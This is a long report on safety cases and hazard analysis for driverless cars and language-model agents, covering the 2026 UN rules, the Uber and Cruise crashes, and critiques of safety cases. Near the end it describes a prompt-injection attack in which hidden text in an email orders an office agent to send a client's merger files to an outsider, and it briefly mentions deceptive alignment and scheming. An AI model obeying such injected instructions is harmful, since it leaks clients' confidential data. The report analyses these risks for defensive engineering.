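In July 2023 the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars. A car with a cone on it would stop, switch on its hazard lights and stay there until somebody removed the cone. The activists opposed the expansion of robotaxi services and posted videos so that others could copy them.

The attack needs no access to the car's software or network. Its total on the five-factor scale from ISO/SAE 21434 is perhaps 1, which rates as highly feasible. The one point is for having to wait until a car stops at a junction. The harm is usually slight, but it could be serious if the car blocked an ambulance or stopped on a level crossing.

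Engineers cannot simply remove the weakness, because the car should stop when something on its bonnet may be blocking a sensor or may be a person. If it ignored objects there, activists could no longer stop it this way, but it would be more dangerous to a pedestrian it had just hit. The designers of the hospital robot faced a similar difficulty, since stopping was sometimes the wrong response there too.

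The cone is foreseeable misuse under Waymo's criterion 1, at least since 2023, and it adds to the count of stopped cars under criterion 6. Criterion 6 compares the expected number of stops with a target rate, which makes sense for confusing roadworks because they occur at a fairly steady rate. However, twenty people with cones can multiply the rate in one evening, and they can choose to stop cars outside a fire station.

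The more promising countermeasures are therefore operational. A remote assistant could check the cameras and let the car creep to the kerb, and roadside staff could wait near enough to remove the cone quickly. The safety case could then include a claim that no disabled car blocks an emergency route for more than a stated number of minutes. The company could support this claim by timing drills in which its own staff put cones on several cars at once.

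### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted two because countries control vehicle safety in two ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a different treaty, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

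The GTR has no direct force in American law. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each country that has signed the treaty is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the GTR, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases. Its consultation runs until at least July 2027.

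Both sets of rules require manufacturers to have a safety management system, produce a safety case, monitor the vehicles in service, and test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, and must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

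Under the draft GTR, the manufacturer must show that it has identified hazards and dealt with them, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The rules focus on the result, so the manufacturer is mostly free to choose its method of analysis, such as HAZOP or STPA. Late amendments to the GTR made some of the requirements more specific (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The manufacturer must record the scope and limitations of each simulation tool it relies on, and describe how the system responds to failures, for example by switching to a backup or giving up some of its functions.

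*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company AUTOCRYPT, says that cybersecurity stays largely in its own regulation, UN Regulation No. 155, and that the GTR is meant to be consistent with it. The two overlap in the reporting of problems. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a computer that matters for safety, and would align these reports with Regulation No. 155 wherever it applies.

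The UN rules separate safety from security, as the car industry's standards already do, with the same risk that neither side covers a particular hazard. For example, a passer-by who misuses a traffic cone is not attacking the car's computer or causing it to fail. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy both regulations without considering the cone, unless it treated misuse by passers-by as a hazard.

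### How an authority judges the case

Under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority reviews the safety case. According to Sidley, the draft GTR would let authorities demand audits, demonstrations or further tests. But the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests, as the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them told the forum in March (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)).

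The authority therefore has to find weak points in an argument, with little to measure the argument against. Draft guidance from the working group leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they define and apply the "competent and careful" standard, and doesn't presume that any method is better than another (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). One company might compare crash rates while another compares reactions in staged conflicts, so an approval in one country may mean something rather different from an approval in another.

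The rules also have gaps that make them hard for assessors to use. In September 2026 Britain submitted a paper listing requirements in the new regulation that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). The forum may adopt its full guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

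In an "end-to-end" system, a single trained model does everything from reading the camera images to choosing the car's actions. Japan has warned in a paper that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the root cause of an accident. These systems are also awkward for hazard analysis, because a method such as SACE works through the design subsystem by subsystem, and an end-to-end model has few subsystems.

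### Europe, Britain and UL 4600

The European Union had rules for driverless vehicles four years earlier, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). An approval authority examines the manufacturer's documents and safety management, checks whether the design deals with the hazards and risks, and confirms the findings with tests. Security falls under UN Regulation No. 155, as it does for other new cars in the EU. The EU regulation also suggests, as a guide, no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. The UN rules do not emphasise such a number.

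In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. These principles, including the 2026 draft, must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. Much like the UN benchmark, this requirement sets a level of safety but does not specify how engineers should search for hazards.

Underwriters Laboratories and the company Edge Case Research produced UL 4600, a voluntary standard whose main author is Koopman. It defines a safety case as one that must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a given use and environment. As Webb and colleagues note, it prescribes no design process or method of analysis. It also calls for a security plan but does not specify how to write one. Its most practical feature is its long lists of things an author might forget, from unusual road users to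 maintenance mistakes.

| | Legal force | Level of safety | Who judges the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding in countries that apply it | Competent and careful human driver | Approval authority |
| UN GTR No. 26 | Needs national legislation | The same | Depends on national law |
| EU 2022/1426 | Binding in the EU | No unreasonable risk, with a suggested death rate | Approval authority |
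| British principles | Draft under the 2024 Act | Careful and competent human drivers, and safer roads | Government |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Acceptably safe, as the case defines it | Independent assessor |

UL 4600 is probably the most useful of these documents for finding hazards, because of its lists, although it has the least legal force. A prompt about people interfering with a stationary car might have led a team to consider the cone. The binding rules let an authority refuse approval when the analysis is poor, provided its staff can recognise a poor one.

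### Finding hazards on public roads

Critics of rules like these object that they move the discovery of hazards onto public roads. If a manufacturer can begin service on the basis of a safety argument, and the authority relies on monitoring to reveal hazards missing from that argument, then pedestrians and schoolchildren are exposed to those hazards without having agreed to it. The school bus problem fits this description well. A television station and a school district brought it to public attention.

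Under the UN rules, a manufacturer must complete its tests and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk before launch, and must then keep checking and reporting how the vehicles perform (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). The motoring federation FIA supports the rules but describes them as the start of a framework that will need continued refinement (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

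The arithmetic supports the regulators on the rarest dangers, because no company could practically prove before launch that its fleet meets the EU's suggested death rate. That rate is one death per ten million hours of driving, or 250 million miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. To show with 95% confidence that its fleet meets it, Waymo would have to drive about three times as far, or 750 million miles, without a death. At two million miles a week, that would take more than seven years, and the software would change many times along the way.

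The argument is much weaker for well-known hazards. In an afternoon, a company can park a school bus on a test track, switch on its lights, send other cars past it and have a remote assistant give the wrong answer. An authority that can demand extra tests should do so for cases like this, where the hazard is known and only its causes are uncertain.

Monitoring also detects only the kinds of problems it is set up to measure. In another paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested possible warning signs on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The time left before a collision scored 0.832. Neither measure would detect a car driving past a stopped school bus on an otherwise empty street, so the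 monitoring has to count broken traffic rules separately, even when nobody was close enough to be hurt.

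## Two self-driving car crashes and the hazards behind them

Outsiders know much more about two earlier crashes than about the school bus incidents. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023. Investigators published what the software determined in each case, so it is possible to ask whether an ordinary hazard analysis would have exposed the danger while engineers could still change the design.

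### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Just before ten at night, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at about 44 miles per hour, with an employee in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. For more than four seconds after that, the software failed to predict her path.

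| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
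| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its type and previous positions, but it discarded those positions each time it reclassified the object. As a result, it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

The system also made no allowance for people who crossed the road outside a crossing. It could predict such a path only for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

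### The missing second, and the missing brakes

When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay so that the system's false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the car did not warn the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, 0.2 seconds before hitting the woman at 39 miles per hour.

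The delay sounds like the fatal mistake, but a rough calculation suggests that removing it would have helped only a little. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. Braking under that limit for the last 1.2 seconds would have reduced the speed by

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second,

or 8 miles per hour, for an impact at about 35. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact would have been at roughly 25. The bigger loss was the four seconds before that. In Uber's simulation of the crash with later software, the car recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time.

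The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority.

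That left only the operator to prevent the crash, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react.

The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision among the contributing factors. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The division had also done too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that usually works.

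### Questions that lead to the Tempe crash

A HAZOP of the software would have examined the flow of information from the object classifier to the path predictor. "Intermittent", one of the guide words proposed for perception in SACE, leads the team to consider a classification that keeps changing. Someone then has to check what the path predictor does with an object's history when its type changes. It deletes the history, which makes a moving person look stationary.

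A fault tree would have started from "the car hits someone crossing the road" and worked down to the protections that would all have to fail for that to happen. With Volvo's automatic braking switched off and the second employee no longer in the car, only Uber's software and one operator remained. The operator was looking down for about a third of this trip, so if the software failed at a random moment, the chance that nobody was watching the road was roughly one in three.

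An analyst using STPA asks when it would be unsafe not to brake. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes the handbook's definition of an unsafe control action, which includes the words "worst-case environment". The analyst therefore can't assume that the operator is alert, and has to consider what happens if the software doesn't brake while the operator is looking at something else.

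In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) drew a bow-tie diagram of the car's protections and compared it with the board's findings. The diagram included the classifier, the path predictor, the operator and the disabled brakes. It left out the regulators and the pressure from Uber's directors to deliver, both of which investigators had identified as causes. Ryan Conmy and colleagues point out that analysts don't normally draw a barrier that doesn't exist. A team that began its analysis after Uber removed the second employee might never have considered that person as a barrier. Comparing each new diagram with the previous version would help, because the team would then have to justify deleting a barrier.

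### What Uber's safety case added

In July 2019 Uber published a safety case framework in GSN. Its top claim, according to Quartz, was that Uber's self-driving cars were acceptably safe on public roads, and the framework covered hardware, software, testing and staff training in a single argument. This was an improvement on the arrangements in Tempe, where engineers relied on the operator to make up for the software's limits and nobody had to show that she could. In a combined argument, the decision to delay braking depends on a claim about the operator's attention, and a reviewer can check whether any evidence supports that claim.

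But Uber published the goals without the evidence. Martyn Thomas (2019) complained in *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"* that the framework did not come close to addressing questions such as how safe is safe enough, and what evidence would show that a car was that safe. He wanted to see one difficult goal, such as cybersecurity, worked out in full.

Uber later sold the division to Aurora, a self-driving vehicle developer whose framework has the same top claim (Aurora). The NTSB had also recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate each assessment. Those recommendations were still open in July 2026, according to BTW Media.

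### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

In the second crash, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat, and fled. The robotaxi hit her too, then pulled forward 20 feet with her underneath (Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024)). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had moved. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises its findings. The woman fell out of view of the lidar, and the left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. After a frontal impact the car would have stayed where it was, but after a side collision it was supposed to clear the road, so it set off for the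 kerb and reached 7.7 miles per hour. It was already in the lane beside the kerb, but the software had not registered this because of an error in its estimate of the car's position.

Philip Koopman told Mission Local (2023), "The vehicle did not know it was dragging a pedestrian down the street." A human driver who had just hit someone and could no longer see her would probably have got out to look.

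Cruise's dealings with the authorities then made matters worse. California's motor vehicle department accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging, and suspended its driverless permits. Cruise insisted that officials had seen the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, reported that staff had believed they were showing regulators the full video, and learned only later that a poor internet connection had prevented it. According to Fortune (2024), the firm also blamed "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The firm's independence was limited because its clients included Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024) notes that its report did not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

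Cruise's chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually closed the robotaxi business. Humanoid Liability, a website about legal claims involving robots, lists a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to federal regulators, $1.5 million paid to NHTSA, and a settlement of between $8 million and $12 million with the victim.

The two investigations did not set out to recommend safety improvements, so Koopman (2024) drew recommendations from their findings in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He questions the industry's reliance on a "minimal risk condition", a supposedly safe state, such as parked at the kerb, that a car should reach after a problem. Reaching it requires moving, which is safe only if the software has an accurate picture of the scene. That picture is least reliable after a collision, because sensors may have broken and people may be lying where the sensors can't detect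 them.

An analyst using STPA would ask when it is unsafe to pull over, and one answer is when somebody is under the car. The software might still command the car to pull over because feedback about what it has hit is missing or misleading. A HAZOP team would find the same hazard by applying the guide word "other than" to the collision type. In a fault tree for "car drives with a person underneath", one branch would be that the software does not detect the person, and the analyst would find that the car has no sensor that could reliably detect someone there.

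Cruise's engineers also had a precedent in the Tempe crash, where the impact pushed the woman under the Volvo. The car carried her with it, and she came to rest 75 feet further on. The NTSB had published these details almost four years before the San Francisco crash.

### How many other scenarios?

Choosing the right question is easy once the answer is known. A fair test has to count everything else the same question would have produced, because a real team has to deal with all of it without knowing which item will end up in an accident report.

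Uber's software classified objects as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or unknown. It could reclassify an object from any of these types to any of the other three, which makes 12 possible changes. If the object could be in the car's lane, in the next lane or beside the road, "intermittent" produces 36 scenarios, and adding day and night makes 72. A Cruise car might hit a pedestrian, a cyclist, a vehicle or an object, which might then be clear of the car, in front of it, under it or out of sight. The software might identify the type of collision correctly or incorrectly. That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 scenarios for the pull-over command alone.

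These numbers are manageable because most of the scenarios share a remedy. All 72 of Uber's scenarios lead to the same rule about deleting an object's history, so one change to that rule addresses them all. For Cruise, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that the car could have waited for a remote employee's confirmation before moving after it hit a pedestrian. Cars would have to wait whenever the software can't rule out that a person was involved, because in this crash it had misjudged the collision. Some cars would block traffic for a few minutes after minor bumps, which matters if an ambulance is behind them, but collisions are rare enough that the waiting would do little harm overall.

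A team only needed to consider that a person could end up under the robotaxi, for whatever reason. It didn't need to foresee a hit-and-run driver throwing somebody in front of the car, which no team would have predicted.

Uber also knew about the Tempe hazard and had made the operator responsible for handling it. Its operators routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them for this with motorised dummies. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

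Hindsight does distort the picture here. A team at Uber could have found the deleted history, recorded it and rated it as minor, on the grounds that a trained person was ready to brake. That rating would have been reasonable if the claim about the operator was true, but critics of safety cases doubt that anyone challenges such claims.

### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is the best-known of these critics. In a post titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, sent to a mailing list for safety engineers, she argued that confirmation bias leads to incorrect safety cases, and that reviewers are as prone to it as authors. Unless something counteracts this bias, she expects a regulator who judges each argument individually to do worse than one who enforces detailed rules based on past accidents. She also doubted that regulators could find enough experts to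 judge the arguments.

Her main example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, which was meant to find dangers of this sort. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and wrote that it "missed the key dangers", as Hawkins recounts. The review found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, so the work became an exercise in documenting what they already believed.

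The Nimrod is good evidence that a worthless safety case can pass review. An independent adviser had been involved, which supports Leveson's point about reviewers. The Nimrod is weaker evidence that safety cases make people less careful, because the dangerous arrangement of fuel and hot pipes had been in the aircraft for decades before anyone wrote the case. People using older ways of managing safety had missed it too.

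Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk and not to assume safety, and he wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written in-house (Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*). Haddon-Cave (2017) later compared the work to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude.

Leveson has also argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have much higher accident rates than others. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* singles this out as a bold claim. The difference proves little by itself, because drilling for oil at sea is more dangerous than most work, however it is regulated. A comparison within one industry is more useful, and the North Sea's record after Piper Alpha gives safety cases some support.

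The objection about bias has held up better. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible, though they dismiss some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write a case only at the end of development. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a case free of this bias.

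### Writing down the doubts

One response is eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. People writing an assurance case list reasons to doubt a claim, called defeaters, and gain confidence in the claim by eliminating them. There are three kinds of defeaters: reasons the claim may be false, reasons the evidence may be unsound, and reasons the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is sound.

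Uber's unwritten claim was that the operator would brake whenever the software could not. Before the crash, the list might have looked like this:

| Defeater | Kind | What Uber knew |
|---|---|---|
| The operator may be looking at a phone | The claim may be false | Occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in under a year |
| A clean record may only mean that nobody looked | The evidence may be unsound | Supervisors rarely watched the recordings |
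| An attentive operator may still brake too late | The conclusion may not follow | The car gave no warning when it began to delay braking |

In this method, confidence is the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, which here would be none out of three. All the facts in the last column were available inside the company, so filling it in requires no hindsight.

The list of defeaters is more valuable than the fraction eliminated, which is easy to misuse as a score. If nine out of ten have been eliminated, the remaining one may still be the one that leads to a death, and an author can raise the score by listing more trivial doubts and disposing of them.

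### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby take the idea further in a method they call Assurance 2.0. Authors build the argument from a small set of standard steps and must justify each one. They record defeaters as they arise, investigate them, and keep the answers in the case so that a reviewer with the same doubt can see how the authors dealt with it. They aim to leave no doubts that could credibly change the decision. Any remaining doubts must be explicit, and somebody has to judge that the risk from them is acceptable.

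Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to weigh evidence against the opposite claim. A test result may fit the claim very well and still be worthless, because it would have turned out the same way if the claim were false. One measure of this is

log [*P*(evidence | claim is true) / *P*(evidence | claim is false)],

which is zero when the evidence can't distinguish between the two.

Uber had never reprimanded the operator in Tempe, and had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Suppose that 98% of attentive operators would have a clean record, and that 90% of inattentive ones would too because supervisors hardly ever watch the recordings. The ratio is then 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, and its logarithm is close to zero. If supervisors checked every operator each week, perhaps only 10% of the inattentive ones would have a clean record, and the ratio would be 9.8.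 These percentages are invented, but a company could measure them by checking a sample of recordings.

This directly addresses confirmation bias, because an author has to imagine being wrong before counting anything as support. But the same author chooses the probabilities, and someone who believes the operators are attentive may well convince themselves that the checks are good.

### Reviewers, indicators and language models

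Independent review is therefore still necessary, and the Nimrod case shows that formal independence is not enough. A contributor to the same mailing-list discussion suggested that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. A reviewer asked to find the most likely way for the car to kill somebody will read a safety case differently from one asked to confirm that it is complete. Reviewers also need access to raw material, since they would have learned more from an hour of recordings from inside Uber's cars than from any summary of its phone policy.

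Some doubts can be checked continuously after launch. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) attaches indicators to each claim to detect when it may be false, and a violated indicator can lead the company to ground its fleet. For the claim about Uber's operators, the obvious indicator is the share of time they look away from the road. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that measure this and sound a chime.

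Researchers have also begun to use language models to suggest defeaters, reasoning that a model has no personal stake in the project. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Usman Gohar and colleagues tested this on assurance cases for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider and for small drones. The models found many of the defeaters experts had identified and proposed some plausible new ones. In another preliminary study that year, Kimya Khakzad Shahandashti, Alvine Belle and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo could interpret eliminative argumentation and generate different kinds of defeaters.

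Both studies are small. They used models far weaker than today's, so they probably understate what is now possible. They measured whether the suggestions were sensible, which is easier to achieve than helping a team find more of the flaws that later cause accidents. A model can also work only with the information it receives. Almost any current model would flag that a person expected to take over in an emergency might not be paying attention. It could hardly flag that the software deletes an object's history unless somebody had given it the design documents.

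## Software agents built on language models

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools. The model reads a request, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again until the job is done. The tools may open files, run code, search the web or send email, so a mistake can delete a company's records or send them to a stranger.

In 2024 researchers began proposing safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. There was no established standard for showing that a model was safe, and the researchers pointed to the use of safety cases in other high-risk industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

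### Capability thresholds

Most safety cases start from a list of hazards, but AI developers start from capabilities a model might develop, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. For each capability, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level at which it must add safeguards. If a model tests below the threshold, the developer can argue that the model is unable to cause that kind of harm.

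In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that capability is only a stand-in for risk. In American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold has no such figure, because the chance of harm also depends on who uses the model, what tools it has and who might attack it.

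Frontier AI companies seem to choose which hazards to consider largely by discussion. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, their frameworks in 2025 mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method for finding hazards.

### Twelve company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what 12 published frameworks commit companies to. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that a framework doesn't mention the subject of a criterion, and 10% means that it barely acknowledges it. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all.

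Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk identification was 16%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 32%.

| Part of risk identification | Result |
|---|---|
| Covering known risks | Nine of the 12 companies track two to four kinds; OpenAI scores highest, with 63% |
| Explaining why other risks are left out | Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% |
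| Searching for unknown risks | Nine companies score 0%, and none scores above 10% |
| Modelling how a risk leads to harm | Meta scores 41% and xAI 31%; the rest score between 4% and 29% |

The third row is directly relevant to the claim that a list of hazards is complete. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI committed to a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly not exhaustive. Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent commitment in the version they scored.

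The scores cover only the companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more than it writes down. Anthropic, for instance, published research in 2022 on open-ended testing for unexpected harms, but it earned no credit. Anthropic also replaced its policy in February 2026, after the scoring, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. But harsh marking can't explain nine scores of zero, because a zero means the framework never mentions the subject. A regulator would find almost no support in these documents for a claim of completeness.

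### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI share the name of an established practice but omit much of its content. In established practice, a safety case records how engineers reduced hazards throughout development, whereas in much of the AI literature, researchers start with a finished model and argue that tests revealed nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made over years, not because they stayed in the air during tests.

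Feakins and colleagues criticize the AI literature for selecting hazards by size. One influential paper restricts its analysis to catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that pursues a slightly different goal from the one its developers intended becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions, and who decides this.

A hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) identifies hazards first and then rates their severity. An analysis that starts from severity instead leaves out the minor versions of a problem, which are the most likely to happen early and give some warning.

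Feakins and colleagues present their own argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and they place two hazardous events under that goal. One is that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

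This improves on a case that consists only of tests at release. But both events come from the literature that the paper criticises, and the example does not show how a team could find others. Feakins and colleagues accept that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should identify.

### Why developers start from capabilities

Ziosi and colleagues give several reasons why developers work this way. A hazard analysis needs a system boundary, but other companies adapt frontier models and build them into products the developer never sees. It also needs an intended use, and a general-purpose model has thousands. Accident records are limited because databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and tend to contain incidents that attracted public attention.

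Older hazard analysis techniques also fit these agents poorly. Ziosi and colleagues write that HAZOP, FMEA and similar methods come from bounded, predictable systems, and that frontier AI strains them. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) decided against using HAZOP or FMEA to study coding agents. They argue that HAZOP assumes well-defined parts with a clear design intent, and that FMEA deals with components one at a time. They also rejected fault trees because a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable triggering event.

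Threat catalogues fill part of the gap. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attack tactics against AI systems, arranged by stage of the system's life. A team can use it to consider which attacks could work on its own product, much as a TARA team works up from known weaknesses. However, a catalogue contains only what somebody has already thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that lists of AI risks can give a misleading sense of completeness.

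These are good reasons not to attempt a full hazard analysis of a model on its own. They are much weaker for an agent with one job and three tools, because its developers have already chosen a purpose, a system boundary and a short list of commands.

### What customers don't receive

A company that builds a software agent on a language model usually buys the model from somebody else. In car making and railways, a supplier of safety-related parts states the conditions under which a part is safe, and the customer builds on that statement. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, found that frontier developers supply nothing comparable.

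They worked through the problem with an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants an agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. RobotCorp could not reuse it, for three reasons:

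- The case covered use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight of the model. A customer buys the model without the oversight.
- Reviewers took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million, a hundred times lower.
- The case contained defeaters that nobody had resolved.

RobotCorp's team therefore had to design its own controls. It also narrowed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. When the team compared its draft with British government guidance on disloyal employees, it found dangers it had missed, such as the agent helping a malicious outsider access the company's systems.

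Barrett and colleagues want developers to supply conditions of safe use, known failures and attack paths, and test results tied to an exact version of the model. Their evidence is a 12-week role-play around one published case, so it shows what information a customer would lack more clearly than how much harm that would cause.

### An office agent

In this invented example, a small law firm builds an agent with tools to read incoming email, search client files, and send email with attachments. When a client asks for a copy of her contract, the agent finds it and sends it.

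Software agents built on language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, an email might contain an order to send the files on a merger to an outside address, written in white text on a white background. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, explain that a tool's output often joins the text the model is working from, where it can influence every later step. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that process email as highly vulnerable to such attacks.

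Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to agents by listing the people affected, what each of them values, and the loss that would follow if the system failed them. The firm's clients value confidentiality, so one loss is that a client's private papers become known to an opponent. The hazard is that confidential information is on its way to someone with no right to it. The command to examine is "send":

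| How "send" could be unsafe | Result |
|---|---|
| Missing | A client does not get her papers before a court deadline |
| Wrongly given | Somebody with no right to a file receives it |
| Too early | A client receives a draft that no lawyer has checked |
| Goes on too long | A former adviser keeps receiving updates |

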